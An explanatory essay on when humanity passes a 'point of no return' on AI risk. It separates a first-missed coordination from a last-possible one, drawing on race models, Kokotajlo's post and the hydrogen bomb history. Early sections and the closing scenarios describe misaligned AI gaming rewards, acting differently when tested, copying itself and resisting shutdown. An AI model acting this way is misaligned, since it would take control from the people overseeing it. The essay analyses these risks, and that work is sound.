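# Humanity's AI point of no return: the first missed or the last possible coordination

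## What it means for humanity to pass a point of no return

A point of no return is a moment after which nobody can avoid some outcome. In debates about artificial intelligence, it usually means the moment after which humanity can no longer prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI, either human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many people now warn that this moment is near, and some that it has passed. But "too late" can mean either that humanity has missed a chance to act together and is heading for catastrophe unless it changes course, or that nothing humanity could feasibly do together would still help.

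### Misaligned AI and catastrophe

An AI system is misaligned if its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes this definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI.

Such a conflict can arise because developers do not write a system's goals into it directly. They train it, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for behaviour close to what they want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. The reward is only a proxy, and capable systems often find unintended ways of collecting it. Training also acts on what a system does and reveals little about why. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training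 but very different behaviour in use. Tests catch less of this than one would hope, because the most advanced systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

A misaligned system could do great harm without malice or even consciousness. Rendall and colleagues borrow Stephen Hawking's comparison to an engineer who floods a valley for a hydroelectric dam and has nothing against the ants that live there. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and almost none can be reached after a shutdown, so a capable system has reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. A system far more capable than people could copy itself across the internet, break into critical infrastructure or persuade its operators to leave it running. People would then lose control, and perhaps their lives, as a by-product of whatever the system was pursuing.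 One of the arguments reviewed in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is about systems that combine advanced capabilities, the ability to plan and act towards goals, and an understanding of their strategic situation, which not every chatbot does.

The likelihood of all this remains in dispute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that it does not exist.

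The main sources also define "loss of control" slightly differently. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the term covers cases with "no clear path to regaining control", whether people give control up passively or AI systems actively undermine it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly. A catastrophe in the sense above is narrower, because the loss must be permanent. A disaster would not qualify if people could still regain control, however costly that was.

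### Why prevention may need several actors at once

Prevention depends on the caution of many organisations, because many are building advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They also argue that building such a system without regard for safety is faster and easier than building a safe one. A careful developer that stops alone therefore leaves the danger in place and may let a less careful one take the lead. Even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious among them can then decide for everyone by going ahead.

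*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios built on game theory, contains a hypothetical case with this structure. Two companies are weeks from releasing similar systems, and each must decide whether to delay for full safety work or to rush, without knowing the other's choice. For either company, the outcomes rank as follows.

| | Rival delays | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company delays** | second-best | worst |
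| **Company rushes** | best | third-best |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and get their third-best outcome, although delaying together would have given both their second-best. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether states face the same trap depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1, assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and uses C for the harm a catastrophe does to each state, whichever state causes it.

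In a simplified version of this set-up, the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that races alone always wins. If both pause, each keeps an even chance of a safe win later, worth 0.5. A state that races alone can expect 0.85 − 0.15C, so it gains by breaking a joint pause only if C is below about 2.3. In that range the states are in the same position as the two companies. Above it, each state would rather keep a joint pause than break it. But a state that expects its rival to race will still race, because the risk of catastrophe is then there anyway and pausing only gives up the chance of winning. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed risk, and rises to 9 if that risk is 5%, which Roussel and colleagues give as a typical median forecast for human extinction.

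The full model allows for unequal states and for uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, and it yields four situations:

- In "Preemption", a race is the only stable outcome. This is most likely when the two states are nearly level.
- In "Trust", a joint pause would be stable, but each state fears being the only one to pause.
- In "Subversion", the leading state pauses and the lagging one races to overtake it.
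- In "Safe Harmony", both states fear catastrophe so much that each pauses out of self-interest.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its 15% figure is based on expert surveys that Roussel and colleagues treat as uncertain. It is useful here because it shows that states can face different coordination problems. In Trust, a reliable way for each state to check on the other might be enough, but in Preemption an agreement would also have to change what each side gains by breaking it.

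It is also unclear to what extent the real actors are in a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that even a mistaken belief in a race could start one, because China may feel compelled to compete if that belief takes hold.

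Here, a coordinated action is an action by several actors that works only if enough of them do their part. An opportunity is a time when they could take a coordinated action that would prevent the catastrophe.

### The date of the catastrophe and the last date for preventing it

If an asteroid were on course for Earth, the last chance to launch a mission to deflect it could pass years before the impact, without anyone noticing. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used this example in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He said that people thinking about such risks "should focus on the time of action" rather than the time of the event. He also said that, by his definition, the existential catastrophe happens at the earlier moment, because that is when humanity loses its potential. In the terms set out above, the catastrophe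 is still the later event, so the earlier moment needs its own name.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) quoted Ord's remark in *The date of AI Takeover* and applied the idea to AI. He was writing partly about careers. Someone who plans to train for years before working on AI risk needs to know when such work will stop being useful, which may be well before any AI system runs the world. He defined the point of no return as the day "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", and gave three examples of how that day might come before any takeover.

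In Kokotajlo's first example, a developer has built a superhuman AI system and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers are about to finish and release their own systems, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned system will be able to oppose the ones they release. The AI conquest might take years, but Kokotajlo regards the outcome as settled.

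The next example involves only weak and narrow AI systems. They have spread through the economy, and capabilities are improving much faster than safety techniques. The systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow AI development or keep them out of positions of power. People who worry about the risk wish they had done more research earlier, or built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

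In Kokotajlo's last example, AI tools for influencing opinion have damaged public reasoning so badly that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the community of people working on the risk has fallen apart or become worse at finding the truth.

He added that influence might decline over several years instead of vanishing in a day, and that the loss might already have begun. If influence declines smoothly, the date of the point of no return depends on how much influence counts as "significant".

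### Who "we" are

In Kokotajlo's examples, "AI risk reducers" mostly lose the power to convince other people. Their main tools are research and argument, so they have run out of options, but developers could still refuse to release their systems and legislatures could still restrict them. The definition therefore depends on which group is meant and what that group can do, which has drawn objections to the post.

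If "we" means humanity, it includes the rival developers in the first example and the governments that could stop them. It may be too late for the worried researchers to persuade anyone but not too late for humanity, which could still avert the catastrophe if the developers held back. Similarly, if the community of risk reducers falls apart, it loses its influence, but governments and companies can still do everything they could before. In general, anything a part of humanity can do is also something humanity can do, so a part's last chance cannot come later than humanity's, though it can come much earlier.

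The wider "we" raises its own difficulty because no one decides for humanity. It has no government that could order every laboratory to stop, and what it "can" do depends on whether enough separate actors do their part. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord (2020) accepted that humanity "is not a coherent agent". He still defended speaking of it as one, because people speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities despite the quarrels inside them. The comparison is limited, since a company's board or a country's government can make a decision and enforce it.

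Treating humanity as a single agent is therefore a working assumption. It lets us ask what people could achieve by acting together, and when that would no longer be enough. It leaves out people's disagreement about whether the danger is real, the rivalry between companies and between states, and the fact that a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI while most people have none. It also leaves out who would bear the burden of stopping.

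These omissions affect what one counts as possible. Interviewed for the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord said that reducing the risk would not be that hard in a "single player game". He thought slowing technology down was extremely difficult in practice, because a country that holds back may simply see others run ahead, and he advised against trying. He preferred to work on institutions that help humanity decide collectively. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, see much the same disunity but draw a different lesson. They regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and they want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand. They say humanity does not yet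 have this ability. A halt that is physically possible today may thus be politically out of reach, but become feasible later if someone does the preparatory work.

### Two meanings of "too late"

A boat with six people aboard is drifting down a river towards a waterfall. Moving it against the current takes at least four rowers, and rowing is tiring, so each person would rather leave it to the others. They plan to stop at a landing stage, which they reach at noon, but each waits for someone else to pick up an oar, and the boat drifts past. They have no other plan to stop. If nobody rows, the boat will go over the falls at one o'clock. Until 12:40, four rowers could still bring it to the bank. After that, the current is too strong even for all six.

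At noon the crew passes the *first-missed point*, the earliest missed opportunity after which the default path (what happens if the actors go on as they are) ends in catastrophe. At 12:40 it passes the *last-possible point*, the latest moment at which some feasible coordinated action can still prevent the catastrophe. The forty minutes in between are the *remaining window*. A passenger who says at 12:20 that the crew has missed a chance and is now heading over the falls is right, but rowing can still save them. If the others are persuaded that rowing is useless, they won't try, and the boat will go over.

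Both points are harder to find for humanity than they are on the river. The first-missed point depends on what "going on as they are" means, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that business as usual is quite hard to define. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from all causes, at about one in three if humanity mostly carried on ignoring the risks. His overall estimate was one in six, because he expected people to respond. The last-possible point depends on which joint actions count as feasible, and Ord disagrees with Barnett and Scher about that.

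Kokotajlo's definition is closer to the last-possible point, because it concerns the loss of an ability. But that ability belongs to a smaller group than humanity, and it is the ability to reduce the risk significantly rather than to prevent it. In the boat example, his risk reducer is a passenger without an oar who can only shout to the rowers. If the falls drown him out at ten past twelve, he has passed his own point of no return, while the rowers still have half an hour.

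## The first missed coordination

When the boat drifted past the landing stage at noon, three things were true. Together they define the first-missed point:

1. A coordinated action was open to the actors.
2. That action would have prevented the catastrophe.
3. Once the actors had let the occasion pass, the default path ended in catastrophe.

If several occasions meet all three conditions, the first-missed point is the earliest of them.

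Changing the story one detail at a time shows what each condition does. Suppose the crew has only three oars at noon and finds a fourth under the floorboards at ten past twelve. Four rowers would have saved the boat at noon, and without them it was heading for the falls. But the crew could not have had four people rowing then, so it had no opportunity to miss. Its first opportunity came when it found the fourth oar.

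Now suppose the crew had all its oars but the posts of the landing stage were rotten. The crew could have rowed there and tied up but didn't, and after noon the boat was on course for the falls. The crew's carelessness made no difference, because if it had tied up, the posts would have snapped and the boat would have drifted on.

Only the third condition fails if the posts are solid again and there is another landing stage upstream, which the boat passes at eleven. The crew could have stopped there and been safe. They still plan to stop at noon, though, so the boat is not yet on course for the falls.

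For the first condition, an action counts as open if the actors have the means to carry it out and know, or could readily find out, what it is meant to prevent. They don't have to be willing, because if unwillingness closed an opportunity, nobody could ever miss one. The crew at noon, for example, was able to row but unwilling to. Knowledge matters because a crew that had no way of learning about the falls did not miss a chance in any useful sense.

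Whether an action would have prevented a catastrophe is harder to judge in reality than in fiction, because the action was never taken. Often one can say only that it would have made the catastrophe less likely. A reasonable standard is that the action would more likely than not have prevented the catastrophe, though a historian could defend a stricter or looser one.

### Three readings of "if nothing changes"

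The third condition depends on what the actors do if they "go on as they are", a phrase people use in at least three ways. It can mean that the actors keep doing what they are doing today, or that they carry out the policies they have announced. It can also mean that they react as a well-informed forecaster would expect, which may include breaking promises or becoming alarmed by a danger they used to ignore.

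Under these readings, the same boat can have three different first-missed points. Suppose the boat reaches landing stages at ten, eleven and noon, and the crew still plans to stop at noon. Nobody has touched an oar since the boat set off. At half past ten the crew quarrels, and three of the six swear that they will not row for the others whatever happens, but nobody changes the plan.

| Reading | What the crew does | First-missed point |
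|---|---|---|
| Fixed conduct | Keeps drifting | Ten o'clock |
| Forecast | Keeps to the plan until the quarrel, then cannot find four rowers | Eleven o'clock |
| Announced policy | Rows to the bank at noon | Noon |

If the crew keeps drifting, it is heading for the falls from the start, and the landing stage at ten is the first chance it misses. A forecaster at ten would still have expected the crew to row at noon, but would no longer expect it after the quarrel, so by that forecast the first fatal miss comes at eleven. Someone who takes the plan at face value thinks the boat is safe until noon. The original story used the plan, so it dated the first-missed point to noon.

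None of the readings is right for every purpose. The fixed-conduct reading leaves out people's responses to danger, which is why Ord's overall estimate of the risk was lower than his estimate for business as usual. Announced policy is only as reliable as the promises behind it. A forecast depends on the forecaster, and the definition works badly for a perfect one. He would have foreseen the quarrel before ten and known that the crew would not row at noon, so the first-missed point would move back to the first landing stage on the river. Historians have a similar problem, since they know how events turned out and may find it hard to believe that they could have gone otherwise.

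A claim that humanity has missed its chance is therefore incomplete until the person making it says which reading they have in mind.

### How far back the search can go

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, one reader argued that anyone pessimistic about aligning AI should think most of the loss has already happened, and should not expect a simple answer about when. In this reader's account, people lost some influence over the outcome when OpenAI launched, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. They lost some in the nineteenth century because Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer, and Samuel Butler, a novelist who wrote about machines evolving, were two people instead of one. They had also lost some much earlier, when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Another commenter suggested that if AI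 cannot be aligned at all, the point of no return was 1837, and that Babbage should perhaps have kept quiet.

These examples are partly jokes, but the argument behind them is serious. An AI takeover would be a physical event with a date, but the date on which people lost the chance to prevent it depends on which alternative histories and means of intervention one considers. The reader thought people were much more likely to lose influence over the future gradually than through one identifiable event, so any single date would be a rough approximation.

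Kokotajlo replied that he had meant to measure the loss against the influence people have now. By this definition, the point of no return comes when people lose most of their current influence, even if they had far more five years ago, so it cannot already have passed.

That is sensible for someone planning a career, who can do nothing about 1960. But if influence declines steadily, nobody ever reaches the point of no return. Suppose that influence halves every two years, and that "mostly gone" means 90% gone. The point of no return is then always about 6.6 years away. Someone asking in 2020 would place it in 2026 or 2027, and someone asking in 2026 would place it in 2032 or 2033. The reply also cannot help anyone who wants to know whether humanity has already missed a chance, because it rules out a "yes" by definition.

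The three conditions rule out most of the list more directly. Wiener chose his research topic alone, so his choice was not a coordinated action, and it is hard to believe he could have solved the problem decades before anyone built a system like today's. Babbage's silence would also have been one man's decision, and nobody in 1837 could easily have found out what it was meant to prevent. Several people founded OpenAI and could have agreed not to, but other organisations were already working towards the same kind of AI, so that agreement alone would probably have prevented nothing. A pact among all these groups might have been an opportunity, and the founding of OpenAI would then be only one part of what was missed.

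How much the third condition adds depends on its interpretation. If it assumes that conduct stays fixed, it excludes 1837 and 1960, because the world as it was in those years would never build a dangerous AI. If it is instead based on what a perfect forecaster would predict, every year before a catastrophe was already on the path to it. The condition then excludes none of those years, and only the other two conditions can.

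People will disagree about how much the actors must have known for a coordination to count as missed. Someone could argue that Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that pursue the wrong purpose was enough for his readers to see the danger.

A more serious difficulty arises when no single failure is decisive. Humanity might, for example, turn down ten agreements that would each have cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, and together would have cut it from 60% to 10%. None of them alone would have prevented the catastrophe, so there is no first missed point, although humanity has plainly failed. One could treat all ten as a single opportunity, but then there is no obvious day on which humanity missed it. The conditions prevent us from tracing the first missed point back to Babbage, but they assume that some particular missed action would have been enough, so they don't answer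 the objection when the loss was gradual.

### The hydrogen bomb as a test case

The atomic bombs of 1945 released energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, known in the 1940s as the "Super", uses such an explosion to fuse light nuclei, and its power has no inherent limit. The United States tested the first one in November 1952, and it was about a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union followed in 1955.

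The outcome here is an arms race in which both countries acquire thermonuclear weapons. It has not led to human extinction so far, but the case is still a useful test because the race did happen and the records show what some of the people involved had proposed instead.

McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the American and Soviet governments may have missed a great opportunity for arms control. Neither ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building the hydrogen bomb.

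#### Wartime decisions

President Roosevelt's decision in 1941 to make the atomic bomb a top priority is the earliest candidate, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to ignite it. Bundy calls it a lonely decision, made out of a mistaken fear of what Hitler was doing. But Roosevelt could hardly have agreed with Hitler that neither would build the bomb, so no coordinated action was open to him. American restraint also would not have stopped other countries from developing the bomb later.

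*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes a more plausible wartime chance to coordinate. By 1944 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, and his deputy James Conant feared a postwar nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. They wanted to approach the Soviets before the war ended, and hoped that the prospect of a hydrogen bomb would persuade Roosevelt and his secretary of war to consider international control. Roosevelt instead kept the bomb project secret. The proposal was real, but it is far from clear that Stalin would have accepted it. The United States did propose international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

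#### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Within weeks some American scientists and politicians were pressing for an all-out effort to build the Super, a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists for advice. The committee met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer.

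*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), by the physicist Herbert York, quotes the 1949 report of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee. The committee thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present hoped to avoid developing it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it.

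Only the pledge was clearly a coordinated action. The majority wanted American restraint whatever the Soviets did, and hoped that others would follow. Bundy found no solid reason that Oppenheimer or Conant ever gave for that hope.

The pledge was more likely to succeed because nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb design would work without testing it. American instruments had just detected the Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that they could detect a hydrogen bomb test too. Each country could therefore check on the other without inspectors, whom Stalin would have refused. If the Soviets broke the pledge, the United States would still have its large stock of atomic bombs.

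Bundy turned the idea into a ban on any thermonuclear test large enough to release material into the international atmosphere. Both countries could have continued their theoretical work. He admitted that hindsight had helped him with the details, but he thought that Fermi and Rabi had already proposed the essential idea.

Fermi, Oppenheimer, and Conant all changed their minds about the Super, which shows how hard it would have been to forecast any of this. According to Galison and Bernstein, Fermi supported work on it in 1944, opposed it in late 1945, and urged it again from early 1947 until October 1949. Oppenheimer and Conant also backed the research from early 1947, despite some doubts, and turned against the weapon shortly after the Soviet test.

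#### Truman's decision of January 1950

In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, three senior officials recommended that President Truman go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Truman asked whether the Russians could build it, was told that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort to develop it.

Bundy thought that Truman made the right decision on the evidence before him. If the United States had held back alone and the Soviets had then succeeded, the political damage to any president would have been severe. But Truman was choosing between holding back alone and racing ahead, and nobody had told him about a third possibility. The advisory committee's members kept their report secret. Fermi and Rabi did not press their idea, and there is no record that anyone asked them to explain it further. There is also no evidence that Dean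 Acheson, the secretary of state and the most influential of the three officials, ever studied it.

The option was open to the president even if nobody presented it to him, because two of his government's advisers had written it down and he could have asked what they recommended. If that kind of ignorance meant he had no opportunity, then a leader who didn't read his reports could not be said to have missed the opportunities described in them.

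#### The proposal of 1952

Vannevar Bush revived the idea while the Americans were preparing their first test. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), he suggested on 6 May that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets gave the same assurance. The arrangement would need no inspection and would show whether the Soviets kept their word.

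Bush also took his case to Acheson. As a second reason for delay, he argued that the test would help the Soviet programme, a claim that Hirsch and Mathews (1990) examine in detail in *The H-Bomb*. The fallout from such an explosion contains evidence that the fusion fuel was highly compressed, and compression was the key to the successful American design. The physicist Hans Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that competent Soviet scientists could have inferred the compression from the debris. Soviet scientists later said they had bungled the analysis, so nobody knows how much the fallout helped them.

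Acheson would not try to change the plan, and nobody asked Truman to postpone the test for the sake of an agreement. The test took place on 1 November.

#### Would restraint have prevented the race?

York worked out what might have happened if the United States had taken the advice of October 1949. To avoid making restraint look too good, he assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint. In both of his alternative histories, they still test a large bomb in August 1953, as they did in reality. That bomb got part of its energy from fusion but was not a true hydrogen bomb. The test then provokes an American crash programme.

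| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

York thought the Soviets would probably have been delayed, because the American test of 1952 had shown that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given clues about how the design worked. Even without a delay, the two countries would have reached the same stage at about the same time. In the meantime, the United States would still have had its atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton one that was probably more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953.

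York's reconstruction is strong evidence that the United States could safely have held back, but much weaker evidence that this would have prevented the race, since both countries have hydrogen bombs by 1958 in each of his alternatives. He did see a chance of a better outcome, because without a crash programme the crucial ideas might have come only after Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and they were more interested in arms control than their predecessors. He put that chance at much less than even, but thought the outcome would have been valuable enough to justify a small risk.

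The evidence about the Soviet programme is also discouraging. A group under the physicist Igor Tamm began work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, more than a year before the American committee met. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* recounts that Soviet leaders saw information from the spy Klaus Fuchs as proof of an intensive American effort, and ordered a stronger one of their own. In fact, the American work had never had high priority. Bundy found no sign of hesitation on the Soviet side, although Soviet sources did not reveal exactly when Stalin decided to go ahead.

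A public American halt probably would not have slowed the Soviet programme, even if fear of American progress drove it, because leaders who had mistaken a neglected project for an intensive one were unlikely to believe the announcement. There is a better reason to doubt that the early Soviet start ruled out an agreement: Fermi and Rabi's pledge could have worked without a pause in Soviet research. If both countries had refrained from testing, neither could have been sure that it had a usable weapon. The early start is weak evidence of whether Stalin would have accepted that bargain, which nobody offered him, and Bundy did not claim that he would have.

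The evidence therefore does not establish a first-missed point for the hydrogen bomb on the "more likely than not" standard. Bundy does show there was a serious proposal that nobody tried.

Even if each of these proposals would have worked, the date of the first fatal miss would depend on how one interprets the default path. Bush and Conant were already predicting an arms race in 1944, so on a forecast like theirs the first fatal miss was Roosevelt's refusal to approach the Soviets. On announced policy, it was Truman's decision of January 1950. The date is later if the default path assumes that people would have kept doing what they were doing, because the hydrogen bomb design that American scientists had in January 1950 did not work. Bethe wrote in a secret 1952 history, quoted by Hirsch and Mathews, that the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to give up. Edward Teller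 and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design only in early 1951, partly by luck. If the scientists had stayed with the old design, the United States would have had no hydrogen bomb to race with. On that reading, the first fatal miss was the government's failure to take up Bush's proposal in 1952.

### A missed chance that leaves others open

The strength of the first-missed point is that it refers to a specific failure. Anyone who claims there was such a point has to identify the action, the people who could have taken it and when they missed the chance. Others can then check the claim and ask why those people did not act, which is a different question from how much blame they deserve. Bundy thought the reasons for inaction were the most useful thing to learn from the hydrogen bomb. His explanations include excessive secrecy, narrow staff work and hostility between the two camps of advisers,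 and he thought such causes were still at work in 1982.

The first missed coordination is a poor guide to what people can still do. Suppose that it was Truman's decision of January 1950. By Bundy's reckoning, a test ban could still have prevented hydrogen bombs at any time before the first test, 33 months later. Calling January 1950 a "point of no return" would have implied that Bush's proposal was useless before he made it. The climate scientist James Hansen avoids this confusion by using a separate term, "tipping level", for a situation that leads to disaster if it continues but that people can still reverse.

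It is harder to say how much of those 33 months was really available. Bundy thought Acheson was almost surely right in 1952 to see the momentum behind the test as irresistible. But Truman could have postponed the test with a single order on any day until 1 November.

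## The last possible coordination

The date of the last chance to ban hydrogen bombs before the first test depends on what counts as being able to stop the test. Truman had the authority to postpone it, and on that basis the chance lasted until 1 November 1952. By Acheson's judgement, the chance had already gone when Bush made his case.

The last-possible point depends on the feasible set, the list of coordinated actions considered open to humanity at a given time. Each action has a latest possible start date, and the last-possible point is the latest of these dates. In the boat, four rowers could reach the bank if they started by 12:40. If the boat also had an anchor that took three people to lift and would hold if dropped by 12:50, the last-possible point would be 12:50, even though rowing would be useless by then. Removing an action from the list therefore either makes the last-possible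 point earlier or leaves it unchanged.

### The ball and the net

One reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that a point of no return makes sense only "relative to a class of interventions". The reader's example was a 1 kg ball in free fall. When does it become too late to stop it from hitting the ground? The question has no answer until someone says what might stop it. If the only means is a net that breaks when the ball's momentum exceeds some limit X, it becomes too late after X/9.8 seconds, because the ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. (The comment calls the limit a force, but the sum works for momentum.)

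Suppose the ball starts 44 metres up and lands after three seconds. A net that can take 9.8 units will catch it only during the first second, and a net twice as strong will catch it during the first two. A net that can take 30 units will catch it at any moment before it lands.

This also led the reader to warn that someone buying a net can't look up the point of no return before deciding how strong the net should be, because that point depends on the net. People face a similar problem if they want to know how long humanity has and only then choose which safeguards to build.

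Kokotajlo largely agreed, and thought most readers already knew that the point of no return described what a group can do. The objection is correct that no single date holds for every purpose. But once the net is specified, the moment it becomes too weak is a physical fact. Two people who disagree about that moment can test the net, whereas with AI, people disagree about which net humanity has.

### Four readings of "feasible"

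Suppose that from 31 December an AI system will be able to resist any attempt to shut it down. Until then, people can stop it by cutting the power to data centres in two countries. Four observers who agree on all the facts could still name four different days as the last on which coordination is feasible, because each means something different by "feasible".

| What counts as feasible | What it requires in this example | Last day to start |
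|---|---|---|
| Anything physically possible | Technicians walk into the right buildings and cut the power | 30 December |
| Only what is technically ready | They also need a list of the data centres, which takes three weeks to compile | About 10 December |
| Only what is institutionally possible | Both parliaments must first pass an emergency law, which takes two months | About 10 October |
| Only what is politically likely enough | Both governments must also have at least a 10% chance of agreeing, and elections on 1 September will bring that chance down to 1% | 31 August |

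Each reading adds one requirement to those in the rows above it. The added requirement doesn't always take extra time. If both parliaments had passed the emergency law a year earlier, the institutional date would also be about 10 December. Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare in this way by building an "Off Switch".

#### Too wide

Taken literally, the physical reading allows almost anything. As one commenter on Kokotajlo's post noted, there is then "basically no" point of no return, because somebody could always type in the source code of a friendly superintelligence. In the example above, even 30 December would not be the last day, because no law of physics prevents someone from typing that code by luck in January.

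But nobody knows which keys to press, and the chance of pressing the right ones by accident is negligible, as is the chance of technicians walking into exactly the right buildings without a list. People can choose to do something only if they know how, or can find out in time. The first-missed point has a similar requirement. Without such a requirement, the last-possible point moves so close to the catastrophe, or even past it, that it is useless.

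#### Too narrow

The political reading has the opposite fault, because it can treat a refusal as an impossibility. At 12:20 the people in the boat have oars beside them, but nobody wants to row. A passenger who considers only what the crew will probably do would conclude it's already too late. Similarly, a government that rejected a treaty could cite its own refusal as proof that the treaty was never possible.

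The remaining window between the two points disappears if the standard for feasibility is strict enough. Suppose the default path is whatever a good forecaster expects, and an action counts as feasible only if the actors are more likely than not to take it. Then whenever the forecaster expects a catastrophe, no action that would prevent it is feasible, so saying that we are heading for disaster is the same as saying that nothing feasible can prevent it.

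Even so, it can be sensible to treat other people's unwillingness as fixed. One rower can't bring the boat in if the other five refuse, and a government has to plan around a rival that won't negotiate. An adviser to the American government and someone writing about humanity as a whole could therefore give different dates for the last possible coordination without contradicting each other. The adviser would treat a Chinese refusal as an obstacle, as an adviser in Beijing would treat an American one, while the person writing about humanity would count both refusals as choices.

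Institutional and political limits are sometimes hard to tell apart. The United States Senate, for example, can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds majority. If forty senators oppose a treaty, its failure could be attributed either to the rule or to their unwillingness. The most workable answer is to treat the rule as a limit if nobody can change it in time, and the votes as choices, since senators can change their minds quickly.

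The institutional reading is usually the best of the four for claims about humanity. It counts what people could do with the powers they have and with tools that exist or that they could build in time. How likely they are to do it needs a separate estimate. Saying that a treaty is possible until 2030 and has a 5% chance of happening is more informative than saying only that it is too late.

### Hard and soft points of no return

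In a 2025 essay, Gabriel Alfour distinguished two points of no return for AI. Humanity passes the hard one when AI systems become powerful enough to stop people from turning them off. It passes the soft one when people no longer want to turn them off, perhaps because the economy, the armed forces or their romantic relationships depend on them. He argued that people underrate the soft point, which he thought would probably come first and be about as difficult to reverse.

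One commenter thought that the soft point had clearly passed. Another brought up OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. So many users liked the old model that the company brought it back for paying customers. This illustrates attachment to an AI system well, but it is weak evidence that people have passed a point of no return, because it involved only one product, which OpenAI had just shown it could switch off.

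The hard point is close to a physical limit, while the soft one is about willingness. Alfour's essay defined the soft point as the moment when people could still turn the systems off in theory but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. A commenter questioned why a lack of political will should count as a point of no return, since it comes and goes. There may be none today, some in a few years, and none again after that. The commenter suggested that mass unemployment might bring opponents of AI to power, or that China's leader might decide that superintelligence had to be stopped and threaten war to get negotiations, but conceded that elections might come too late because four years is a very long time at the current pace of AI development.

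Alfour replied that he had expressed himself badly. He meant a point of no return only "when there's no going back". That requires everything to be so captive that no independent will to govern is left, not just that nobody wants to regulate AI right now.

The reply answers the objection but changes what the soft point is. If the members of a parliament got all their information and advice from the AI systems they were supposed to control, they could still vote, but they could no longer reach a decision that the systems had reason to prevent. That parliament would have lost an ability, so the institutional reading already covers its case. The original soft point then covers only ordinary reluctance, which people can get over.

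From outside, however, it can be hard to tell whether governments can't act or won't. Alfour thinks humanity has already lost some options. He believes a single member of the G20 group of large economies could once have made banning superintelligence a priority on its own, and that this is no longer conceivable. The commenter, looking at the same governments, thought it was still quite conceivable.

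### Chances that come back

The commenter's objection is also relevant to dating the last-possible point. Suppose that in 2030 and 2031 two governments would be willing to sign a treaty halting AI development. Elections then bring in opponents of the treaty, who govern from 2032 to 2035, and its supporters return to power in 2036. In this example, an action counts as feasible only while both governments would agree to it.

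The chance to coordinate closes on 1 January 2032. If AI systems become impossible to shut down at the start of 2038, the chance reopens for the two years before that, and the last-possible point is the end of 2037. If they become impossible to shut down at the start of 2034, the chance never reopens, and the last-possible point was the end of 2031. The news on 1 January 2032 would be the same in both cases, so people could tell whether the last chance had gone only if they knew how politics and technology would develop.

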